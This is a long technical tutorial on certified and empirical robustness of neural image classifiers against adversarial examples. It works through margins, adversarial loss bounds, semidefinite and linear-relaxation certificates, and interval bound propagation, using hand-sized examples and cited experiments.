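# Certified and Empirical Robustness: Guarantees for Individual Test Points and Defences Without Proofs

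## Adversarial loss and the two ways to bound it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and are often very accurate on ordinary pictures. However, a change too small for a person to notice can make them output a wrong label. An input that an attacker has altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that imperceptible changes can make a well-trained network mislabel almost every digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

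Many proposed defences failed soon after publication. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, call this an arms race, because each defence withstood the attacks known at the time and then fell to a stronger one. Empirical robustness is a record of which attacks a network has withstood. Certified robustness requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change within stated limits to a given input alters the label a given network assigns it.

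A proof needs an exact claim. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that nobody can write down precisely when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. It is much easier to define precisely what it means for small changes to a picture to leave the network's label unchanged.

### The classifier and the attacker

A classifier with k classes computes k scores for an input x and outputs the class with the highest score. The input is a list of numbers. An MNIST picture has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture, a small colour photograph from one of ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1, as in the experiments of *A Certified Robustness Framework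 for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

The threat model is the set of changes that the attacker may make. Here the attacker may change the original input x to any x′ in the ball of radius ε around x, meaning any x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. The network is trained and fixed, and the attacker may know everything about it, including its weights.

The norm determines how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a picture has four pixels with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Raising all four by 0.1 is a change of ℓ∞ size 0.1 and ℓ2 size √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. Raising only the darkest pixel, by 0.2, has the same ℓ2 size, but its ℓ∞ size is 0.2. An ℓ2 limit of 0.2 therefore permits both changes, while an ℓ∞ limit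 of 0.1 permits only the first. *SoK*, a survey of certification methods (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), illustrates the two-pixel case, where the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a circle.

An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3 per cent of the range. A value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0 because pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) includes this condition in the threat model. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture move by 8/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1.74, so a radius can only be interpreted together with its norm. Raghunathan and colleagues call the ball of allowed changes a commonly used proxy for imperceptibility, which is hard to define.

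### Margin and adversarial loss

Write y for the correct class and f with a subscript for the score of a class. The margin at an input x′ is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x')$$

With a score of 7.1 for the correct class and 5.0 for the runner-up, the margin is 2.1. A negative margin means that the network outputs a wrong label. Robustness depends on the worst-case margin, the smallest value of m(x′) over the ball. If it is above zero, no permitted change makes the network's answer wrong. Raghunathan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use the opposite sign, subtracting the correct score from the wrong one, so in their formulas a negative value indicates safety.

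Adversarial loss expresses the same idea as a penalty: it is the highest loss at a point over all inputs that the threat model permits. The simplest version is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if some permitted input produces a wrong label and 0 if none does. (A tie between two classes is best counted as an error, which is why a certificate demands a margin strictly above zero.) Training needs something smoother, and the usual choice is cross-entropy:

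$$L(x', y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} \exp\big(f_i(x') - f_y(x')\big)\Big)$$

For two classes, the loss depends only on the margin. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a margin of 0 gives log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. With any number of classes, if the loss is below log 2 everywhere in the ball, every wrong class scores below the correct one, so an upper bound below log 2 on the adversarial loss proves robustness. With many classes, a prediction can be correct even when the loss is above log 2. For example, if nine wrong classes each score 1 below the correct one, the loss is about 1.46. Verifiers therefore usually work with margins directly.

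### Why the exact value is hard to find

Bounds are useful because the worst-case margin is hard to compute. The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear units, most commonly ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. With every ReLU's state fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to minimise. But a permitted change to the picture can switch ReLUs on or off, and if n of them can go either way, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. An attacker who uses gradient descent to reduce the margin may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point.

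Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete in their 2017 paper introducing the Reluplex verifier (recounted in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). An efficient method for every instance would therefore yield efficient methods for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One of these is 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding yes/no values that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which needs at least one of three statements to be true. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows the connection directly by turning any such puzzle into a network with one hidden layer, which has four ReLUs per condition plus one idle unit. The network's highest output, over inputs between 0 and 1, is exactly one third of the largest number of conditions that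 can hold together, so finding that maximum solves the puzzle.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar hardness result even for networks with a single input and layers only four units wide. Approximation is also hard. Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method could certify.

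These results concern the worst network anyone could construct, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. In practice the difficulty varies widely. Tjeng and colleagues ran an exact solver on two MNIST networks with the same architecture, each with 4,804 ReLUs, but trained differently. The solver averaged 3.5 seconds per digit on one and 136 seconds on the other. The network that took longer had about 546 ReLUs that could be either active or inactive within the ball, compared with about 121 for the other.

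### Bounds from below and from above

Since the exact value is usually out of reach, researchers approach it from both sides. For one network, one input and one threat model,

$$\text{loss found by an attack} \;\leq\; \text{true adversarial loss} \;\leq\; \text{computed upper bound}$$

The left half of the inequality holds because the true adversarial loss is a maximum over the ball. An attack produces one input in the ball, so the loss there cannot exceed that maximum, however the attacker found the input. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) stresses that a search of this kind cannot guarantee that no adversarial example remains.

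The right half of the inequality relies on a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every output the network can produce from the ball. The maximum over this set is easier to compute and is never lower than the true maximum. Methods of training for robustness divide in the same way. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) places adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs, at the lower end of the inequality and certified training, which uses computed bounds, at the upper end.

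For margins the order is reversed, because a higher loss means a lower margin. The proven lower bound is at or below the worst-case margin, which is at or below the margin the attacker reached. If an attack reduces a point's margin from 2.0 to 0.6 and a verifier proves that it cannot fall below −0.3, the worst-case margin is between −0.3 and 0.6. That interval includes zero, so the point may or may not be safe. If a better verifier proved a lower bound of 0.2, the point would be known to be safe. A lower bound of −50 would also be valid but useless, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

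A verifier is sound if it never certifies a point for which an adversarial example exists. Any verifier that uses a correctly computed upper bound on the loss is sound, though some methods that rely on random sampling are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it decides for every point whether an adversarial example exists. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes completeness as the absence of false alarms. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify a point, the network may be vulnerable there or the bound may just be loose.

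### From losses to accuracies

Applied to a whole test set, the two bounds give the percentages that papers report. Certified accuracy is the share of test points that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has found a certificate at the stated radius. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a stated set of attacks; *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) emphasises that this set is fixed, whereas a certificate holds however the attacker chooses the change. True robust accuracy, the share of points with no adversarial example in the ball, lies between them:

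$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

This holds only when all the figures refer to the same network, test points and threat model. A certified accuracy from one network and an attack result from another do not bracket the robust accuracy of either.

Ten invented test points show how the counting works.

| Point | Margin on the original input | Lowest margin an attack reached | Proven lower bound on the margin | Verdict |
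|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | certified |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | certified |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 | certified |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 | certified |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.2 | −0.4 | undecided |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −1.1 | undecided |
| 7 | 1.8 | 0.1 | −1.9 | undecided |
| 8 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −2.3 | attacked |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.3 | −3.0 | attacked |
| 10 | −0.7 | −2.1 | −3.8 | already wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is 90 per cent. Of the ten points, four have certificates and seven survive the attacks, so true robust accuracy is between 40 and 70 per cent. A stronger attack might break point 7 and lower the upper limit to 60 per cent, and a tighter bound might certify point 5 and raise the lower limit to 50. Either result would narrow the range without changing the network. Three points remain undecided, and the verdicts on the other seven are final. If a point were both certified and successfully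 attacked, the verifier or the attack would contain a mistake.

Certified accuracy thus depends on the verifier as well as on the network. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, count a point as certified if any one of several sound methods certifies it. On an MNIST network whose true robust accuracy could be at most 48 per cent, adding a cheap verifier to an expensive one raised the certified share from 22 to 36 per cent. (Readers of that paper should know that it applies the term "empirical robust accuracy" to the certified share.)

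The usual tests for ℓ∞ attacks are MNIST at radii 0.1 and 0.3, and CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. MNIST can be tested at larger radii because its digits are close to pure black and white, while the photographs in CIFAR-10 carry information in much finer shades.

For a few small networks, the two bounds have met. Tjeng and colleagues examined an MNIST network at the unusually large radius of 0.4, where a standard gradient-based attack left 60.8 per cent of the test digits correctly classified and the best earlier certificates covered 37.5 per cent. Their complete verifier decided every digit and showed that the true figure was 51.0 per cent, so the attack had overstated the network's robustness by almost ten points. On a different network, with a single layer of 500 ReLUs and a radius of only 0.1, the same verifier could not decide about 16 per cent of the digits within the limit of twenty minutes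 each. An older, incomplete method had certified 372 of these.

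## From a bound on adversarial loss to a guarantee for one test point

A verifier certifies a test point when its upper bound on the adversarial loss is below the loss of every misclassified input. For the 0-1 loss, any bound below 1 is enough, because the loss can only be 0 or 1. If the verifier bounds the margin instead, it must prove a lower bound above zero.

For cross-entropy, the threshold is ln 2 (about 0.693), which is the loss when the network gives the correct class a probability of one half. A loss of L corresponds to a probability of e^(−L), so an upper bound of 0.9 on the loss guarantees only that the correct class has a probability of at least about 0.41. That bound alone doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because the wrong class could have a probability of 0.59 if there are two classes, and 0.41 might or might not be the highest probability if there are ten.

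Working with margins also avoids a source of imprecision in the loss bound. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, compute a lower bound on the correct class's margin over each wrong class separately, then put these bounds into the cross-entropy formula to get an upper bound on the adversarial loss. This upper bound is valid but pessimistic, because it assumes that a single altered picture can bring every wrong class to its worst case at once.

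With margins, every wrong class needs a positive bound, so a digit needs nine bounds and a photograph from the ImageNet-1k dataset needs 999. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) merges these into a single optimisation problem by adding a yes/no variable for each wrong class to select the one with the smallest margin.

### Linear classifiers, where the bound is exact

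In a linear classifier, the margin over one wrong class is w · x plus a constant, where w is the correct class's weights minus the wrong class's weights. For example, a classifier with three inputs might have w = (0.5, −1, 0.25) and a margin of 0.3 at x, with an attacker who may change each input by up to ε = 0.1. Lowering the first input by 0.1 reduces the margin by 0.05, raising the second by the same amount reduces it by 0.1, and lowering the third reduces it by 0.025. The largest possible drop is 0.175, so the margin cannot fall below 0.125 and the point is certified.

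In general, the drop is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries and is here 1.75:

$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} m(x') = m(x) - \epsilon \, \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The equality holds because the attacker can actually make this change. The certified radius, the largest radius at which a method can certify the point, is 0.3/1.75 ≈ 0.171. The attacker can force a tie at exactly that radius, so the guarantee covers every smaller radius but not this one. If the limits on pixel values block part of the change, the guarantee still holds but is more conservative than necessary. For example, if the second input is already 0.95, it can rise by only 0.05, so the true drop is 0.125.

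The formula also explains why imperceptible changes can greatly reduce the margin. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has a weight difference of 0.01, the ℓ1 norm is 7.84, and changes of 0.1 per pixel can together move the margin by 0.784. For an attacker with an ℓ2 limit, the Euclidean length of w replaces its ℓ1 norm. In the three-input example that length is about 1.15, so with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 the margin can drop by at most about 0.115.

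### One hidden layer: why the gradient at the point is not enough

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan and colleagues carry this argument over to networks with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies the d inputs by a weight matrix W, applies a nonlinear function σ to each of the h results, and weights these to get the class scores. If V with a subscript stands for the second-layer weights of a class, the margin of the correct class y over a wrong class i is

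$$m(x) = v^\top \sigma(Wx), \qquad v = V_y - V_i$$

The paper's reversed sign convention also changes v to −v, but the maximum drop derived below is the same for both. Converting the paper's formulas means subtracting the drop from the margin instead of adding it.

A network with two inputs and two hidden ReLUs is small enough to follow by hand. Let its margin be

$$m(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

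so that W has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and v = (−1, −1). The constant 1 has no effect on how the margin changes. At the input x = (−0.1, 0) both ReLUs are off and the margin is 1. The attacker may move each input by up to ε = 0.35.

Treating the network as linear near x does not give a valid certificate, because the margin can fall further than the linear estimate. The estimate replaces w with the gradient of the margin at x, which lists how fast the margin changes with each input. The estimated drop is then ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm. The fast gradient sign method, an attack from 2014, uses this same approximation to choose its change to the picture. In the example, the gradient at x is zero, so the estimated drop is zero. But an attacker who moves to (0.25, 0.35) switches the first ReLU on and lowers the margin to 0.4. If the constant had been 0.5 instead of 1, the network would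 have made a mistake there, and the gradient at x would still have been zero.

Training can make this problem worse. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that defences which shrink the gradient at the training points tend to produce sharp curvature nearby. An attacker then learns very little from the gradient at those points, though the adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this effect gradient masking.

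The remedy is to consider the gradient everywhere in the ball. Along a straight line from x to an altered input x′, the total change in the margin is the sum, or more exactly the integral, of the changes at each step. The line never leaves the ball, so no step can be steeper than the steepest point in it:

$$m(x') \;\geq\; m(x) - \epsilon \max_{\tilde{x} \in B_\epsilon(x)} \lVert \nabla m(\tilde{x}) \rVert_1$$

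This inequality holds despite the kinks in ReLUs because the gradient exists almost everywhere. In the example, the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 2 wherever at least one ReLU is on, which guarantees a margin of at least 1 − 0.35 × 2 = 0.3. The true worst-case margin is 0.4.

### From the gradient to a quadratic program

For a real network, finding the steepest point in the ball is itself intractable. With one hidden layer, however, the gradient has the simple form Wᵀ diag(v) s, where diag(v) is the matrix with v on its diagonal and s lists the slopes of the hidden units, 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off. The input affects the gradient only through s. Raghunathan and colleagues ignore that dependence and let each slope take any value between 0 and 1. Some combinations of slopes may not occur at any input in the ball, so this step can loosen the bound, but the bound remains valid.

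One more substitution removes the ℓ1 norm. The sum of the absolute values of a list is the largest total obtainable by multiplying each entry by some number between −1 and 1. Writing t for these multipliers gives

$$q = \max_{s \in [0,1]^h,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s, \qquad m(x') \geq m(x) - \epsilon\, q$$

The margin can fall by at most q per unit of ε, so q takes the place of the ℓ1 norm of w from the linear case. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds ¼, so q is a quarter as large for sigmoid units.

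### From the quadratic program to a semidefinite one

The unknowns s and t multiply each other, so the problem can have many local maxima. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups to cut as many links as possible. In 1995, Goemans and Williamson found a good approximation to MAXCUT using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. Raghunathan and colleagues adapt their method.

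They first rescale the slopes to run from −1 to 1 by writing s = (1 + r)/2, and collect everything in one vector u = (1, t, r) with D = d + h + 1 entries. The quantity to maximise becomes ¼ uᵀMu, with

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & v^\top W & 0 \\ W^\top v & 0 & W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v) \\ 0 & \mathrm{diag}(v) W & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

(Anyone who implements the method should use this form. The matrix in the paper attaches the constant 1 to the slopes instead of to t, which gives a different program and can understate the possible drop.)

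The expression uᵀMu depends only on products of pairs of entries of u. Put all these products into a matrix P. Its diagonal entries are squares of numbers between −1 and 1, so none exceeds 1. It is also positive semidefinite, which means that zᵀPz is never negative for any vector z. The relaxation keeps these two properties and drops the requirement that P come from a single vector u:

$$q \;\leq\; q_{\mathrm{SDP}} = \tfrac{1}{4} \max_{P \succeq 0,\; \mathrm{diag}(P) \leq 1} \langle M, P \rangle$$

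⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of M and P. Every matrix that was allowed before is still allowed, so the maximum cannot decrease. Because the new problem is convex, a solver cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

The relaxation replaces each number in u with a vector of length at most 1, and the product of two numbers with the dot product of their vectors. This loosens the bound because vectors can be at right angles, while numbers can only agree or disagree in sign. In the two-ReLU example, the maximum occurs when the vectors for the two slopes are perpendicular. It rises from 2 to 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which reduces the guaranteed margin from 0.30 to about 0.16.

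### Why a half-finished calculation still certifies

The semidefinite program has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. For any list c of D numbers,

$$\langle M, P \rangle \;\leq\; D \cdot \lambda^{+}_{\max}\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{D} \max(c_j, 0)$$

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, or zero if all eigenvalues are negative. The proof is short. Split ⟨M, P⟩ into ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ and the sum of the products of each c with the matching diagonal entry of P. The first part is at most the largest eigenvalue times the sum of P's diagonal, which is at most D. The second part is at most the sum of the positive c's, because the diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1.

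So every choice of c gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the value of the semidefinite program. A solver that stops early on the dual therefore still returns a valid certificate, though a looser one than it could have been, whereas stopping early on the original maximisation may give a value too low to be a valid bound. In the example, setting every entry of c to zero bounds the drop at 3.06 per unit of ε. Setting c = (2, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which is the optimum with some entries rounded up, lowers the bound to 2.5.

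Raghunathan and colleagues compare their certificate with two that take less computation. Each of these multiplies √d, the length of v and a norm of W. The first uses the spectral norm, the most by which W can stretch any vector. The second uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of W's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. The table shows all three certificates for the two-ReLU network.

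| Method | Largest drop in margin per unit of ε | Resulting margin at ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at x only (not a valid bound) | 0 | 1.00 |
| True worst case | 1.71 | 0.40 |
| Quadratic program | 2 | 0.30 |
| Semidefinite program | 2.41 | 0.16 |
| Dual, rounded choice of c | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| Spectral norm | 2.83 | 0.01 |
| Dual, all c zero | 3.06 | −0.07 |
| Frobenius norm | 4 | −0.40 |

The last two rows leave the point undecided, although it is safe by a comfortable distance.

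Neither x nor ε appears in the semidefinite program, so a user solves it once for each pair of classes and can then certify any number of test points at any radius with a subtraction. The ten digits form 45 pairs, which took about ten minutes each, or around eight hours per network.

### The MNIST experiment of 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the certificate at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on five MNIST networks with the same architecture and 500 hidden units. They trained one network normally, one with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the weights, one with a penalty on the spectral norm, one with adversarial training, and one, SDP-NN, with the dual bound in its training loss. To get a lower bound on the error, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from five random starting points for each digit. PGD is an attack that takes many small gradient steps and returns to the ball whenever a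 step leaves it.

The semidefinite bound was tighter than the spectral and Frobenius bounds on all five networks, but its distance from the attack result varied widely. On the network with the Frobenius penalty, the bound was fairly tight and confirmed that the network was not robust. The adversarially trained network had a low error under the attack, about 11 per cent, but the certificate's upper bound was far higher. Only SDP-NN combined low error under attack with a useful bound. Both networks with norm penalties had higher error under this one attack than SDP-NN's certified maximum error under any attack in the ball.

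The comparison also included LP-NN, a network of the same size supplied by Wong and Kolter, whose training loss contained a bound from linear programming. Both bounds were applied to both networks. The figures are error rates, so a bound of 35 per cent means a certified accuracy of 65 per cent.

| Network | Error under PGD attack | Semidefinite bound on error | Linear-programming bound on error |
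|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-NN | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| LP-NN | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each network gets a meaningful certificate from the method used to train it and an almost worthless one from the other method. For SDP-NN, the linear-programming bound certifies only 1 per cent of the digits, although at least 65 per cent are safe. A high bound on the error is therefore weak evidence that a network is vulnerable, especially if its training did not use the method that produced the bound.

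Later work on SDP-NN gives a fairly good estimate of how much of the gap between 15 and 35 per cent was real vulnerability. The complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues placed the true error of this single-layer network between 14.4 and 30.8 per cent. It left this range because it ran out of time on about 16 per cent of the digits. The older certificate had settled 372 digits that the verifier did not, or 3.7 per cent of the test set, so the two methods together lower the upper limit to about 27 per cent.

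*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) used a different semidefinite program. The equation z = ReLU(a) holds exactly when z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0, and the program relaxes these conditions for one input at a time. On a sample of 1,000 digits, it left 20 per cent of the points uncertified for SDP-NN, down from 35 per cent with the earlier certificate, while the attack succeeded on 15 per cent. Most of the original gap between the uncertified share and the attack's success rate was therefore due to looseness in the earlier certificate.

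The same paper gives the reason. Because the first certificate leaves x out of the calculation, it allows for the steepest gradient anywhere in the input space, including at inputs that look nothing like a digit. An adversarially trained network may be flat around real digits and steep elsewhere, and the bound reflects the full steepness. The newer program avoids this but must be solved again for each digit, which took Raghunathan and colleagues about 25 minutes on a four-core processor. For an adversarially trained network with three hidden layers, the program left 18 per cent of the points uncertified, while the error under attack was 9 per cent.

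*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) proves that, for a restricted form of the attack problem and under mild assumptions, the newer certificate is exact for networks with one hidden layer. It also explains why the certificate is usually conservative for networks with several. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) describes a way to compute the certificate with less memory, using a solver whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of units. On two networks not specially trained for verification, the solver raised certified accuracy from 1 to 88 per cent on MNIST and from 6 to 40 per cent on CIFAR-10.

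### Finding a point's certified radius

A certificate at a fixed ε is a yes-or-no result. The certified radius carries more information, since it ranks points by how much change they provably tolerate. It is also one side of a bracket:

$$\text{certified radius} \;\leq\; \text{distance to the nearest adversarial example} \;\leq\; \text{size of the smallest successful attack found}$$

The 2018 certificate gives the radius without a search. For each wrong class, the margin at x is divided by the certificate's bound on how much that margin can drop per unit of ε, and the radius is the smallest result. In the two-ReLU example the radius is 1/2.41 ≈ 0.41, while the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.55.

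Most other methods compute bounds that depend on ε in a more complicated way, because a larger ball also loosens the relaxation. The lower bound on the margin still only decreases as ε grows, so it reaches zero at a single radius. Wong and Kolter find this radius with Newton's method. They compute the bound and its slope at a trial radius, follow a straight line with that slope to zero, and use the radius there as the next trial. Five or six steps are enough. On MNIST, the correctly classified digits had certified radii of around 0.007 in a conventionally trained network and around 0.1 in one trained for certification at that radius. Misclassified digits tended to lie closer to a decision boundary.

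A certified radius can be small because small changes fool the network or because the method certifies less than the network can tolerate. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for 100 digits on small MNIST networks and compared it with the best radius that several incomplete methods could certify. For ℓ∞ changes, the certified radius was on average less than half the true distance. At that ratio, a network that tolerates changes of up to 0.1 to a digit would be certified only up to about 0.05.

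### When the correct label is unknown

All of the calculations so far start from the margin of the correct class, which is known during testing but not when the classifier is in use. The same calculation also works with the predicted class in place of the correct one. A positive bound then proves that every input within ε of x receives the same label as x, though that label may be wrong. If a network reads a badly written 7 as a 1 with a large margin, the certificate will guarantee that small changes to the picture leave the answer at 1.

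Wong and Kolter use this weaker guarantee to detect attacks. Their rule accepts an input if its predicted label has a certificate at radius ε and flags it otherwise. Suppose an attacker takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and changes it by at most ε, so that the network gives a wrong label. The original lies within ε of the altered picture, so if the altered picture had a certificate, the network would give the original the same wrong label. But the network classifies the original correctly, so the altered picture has no certificate and the rule flags it.

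The rule also raises false alarms, because some unaltered pictures lie close to a decision boundary and for others the bound is too loose. In the convolutional MNIST network that Wong and Kolter trained for certification at radius 0.1, 5.8 per cent of the test digits lack a certificate for the correct label, including the 1.8 per cent that the network misclassifies. Some of the misclassified digits may have a certificate for their wrong label, so the rule would flag between 4.0 and 5.8 per cent of the unaltered digits. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures in the same format, the corresponding range is 12.8 to 34.5 per cent. With a conventionally trained MNIST network, the method certifies no digit for the correct label at this radius, so the rule would flag every digit that the network classifies correctly.

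The guarantee of no missed attacks also requires that the attacker change the picture by at most ε and that the network classify the original correctly. A larger change may move the picture well inside the region of a wrong class, where the label is stable and the rule accepts it. If the network misclassified the original, a certificate on the altered picture shows only that both pictures get the same wrong label.

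An attacker can still cause false alarms in a system that rejects flagged inputs. Suppose a clean picture has a certificate at exactly ε. An attacker who moves it by ε cannot change its label, but the altered picture may lie so close to the boundary that it loses its certificate and is rejected. To prevent this, the label must be stable within 2ε of the clean picture, and the verifier must be able to prove stability at ε around every altered version.

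## Computing the bound for a deeper network

The first semidefinite certificate relies on the simple gradient of a network with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, each layer of ReLUs feeds the next, so a verifier has to bound each layer before it can bound the one after it. The fastest method takes about as long as two ordinary predictions, and the slowest can run for days on a single image.

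The two-ReLU network from the last section, with a new constant and a larger ball, is small enough to try every method by hand:

$$m(x) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The original input is (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5, and the attacker may set each input to any value from −1 to 1. The worst-case margin is 0.5, which the attacker reaches at (1, 0), for example, where both ReLUs output 1. The point is therefore safe, but not every method can prove it. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same pair of ReLUs to compare relaxations.

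We write a for the inputs to a layer's ReLUs and h for their outputs. Then a = Wh′ + b and h = max(a, 0), where h′ is the previous layer's output, or the picture itself for the first layer.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit. If each entry of h′ lies within a distance r of some midpoint μ, then

$$W\mu + b - |W|\,r \;\leq\; a \;\leq\; W\mu + b + |W|\,r$$

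where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the range of h, and its midpoint and half-width go into the same formula for the next layer. In the first layer every r is ε, so the formula reduces to the one for linear classifiers.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2. The margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, so the point stays undecided.

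A margin of −1.5 would require both ReLUs to output 2 at once. Then x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2, so x₁ = 2, which is outside the ball. The intervals don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same inputs, and this makes the bounds looser as depth grows. Suppose a layer with no ReLUs turns a pair (p, q) into (p + q, p − q). Two such layers return (2p, 2q), so the true range doubles, but the computed interval becomes four times as wide. After ten such layers, the interval is 32 times as wide as the true range.

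The method needs two matrix multiplications per layer and bounds every unit in a single pass through the network. When it fails to certify a point on an ordinary network, the user learns almost nothing about whether that point is safe. It is useful mainly on networks whose training kept the intervals narrow.

### Enclosing each ReLU in a triangle

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the layer before. Let l and u be known lower and upper bounds on a unit's input a. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and h = a. If u is at most 0, it is always off and h = 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and Wong and Kolter replace its ReLU with three inequalities:

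$$h \geq 0, \qquad h \geq a, \qquad h \leq \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}$$

On a graph of h against a, these inequalities enclose a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU itself. Minimising the margin is now a linear program. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so each ReLU's output is at most a/2 + 1. At (1, 0), the triangle allows both ReLUs to output 1.5 instead of 1, and the minimum of the linear program is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

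A general-purpose solver would need a variable for every unit in the network and a separate run for every wrong class. Wong and Kolter considered this impractical, so they used the dual instead. As with the semidefinite program, any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid bound. They computed such a solution with one backward pass through a network almost identical to the one that computes gradients. CROWN, another method from 2018, gets the same kind of bound by substituting the lines directly, which is easier to follow.

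Suppose that the margin is at least g · h + d, where h is the output of some layer. The pass replaces each h with a line in a, choosing a line that keeps the bound valid:

| Unit | New coefficient, on a | Added to d |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | g | 0 |
| Always off | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, g negative | g u/(u − l) | −g u l/(u − l) |
| Unstable, g positive or zero | α g, for any α from 0 to 1 | 0 |

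A negative g calls for an upper limit on h, which is the top side of the triangle. A positive g calls for a lower limit, and any line h ≥ αa with α between 0 and 1 will do. With g′ for the new coefficients, the pass then moves back through the weights:

$$g \leftarrow W^\top g', \qquad d \leftarrow d + g' \cdot b$$

Once the backward pass reaches the input image, it gives a linear lower bound on the margin, with coefficients g and constant d. The minimum of this bound over the ball is g · x + d − ε‖g‖₁.

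In the example, the pass starts with g = (−1, −1) and d = 2.5. Both units are unstable with negative coefficients, so g′ = (−½, −½) and each unit lowers d by 1, leaving d = 0.5. Multiplying by the weights gives g = (−1, 0), so m(x) ≥ 0.5 − x₁ and the lower bound is −0.5. The two x₂ terms cancel in this calculation but not in interval arithmetic, which does not account for the units' shared dependence on x₂.

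### Bounds for the layers in between, and their cost

Each triangle depends on its unit's bounds l and u, which are not known in advance in deeper layers. The verifier computes them one layer at a time by running the same backward pass with a hidden unit's input in place of the margin. Loose bounds in early layers make the triangles in later layers larger.

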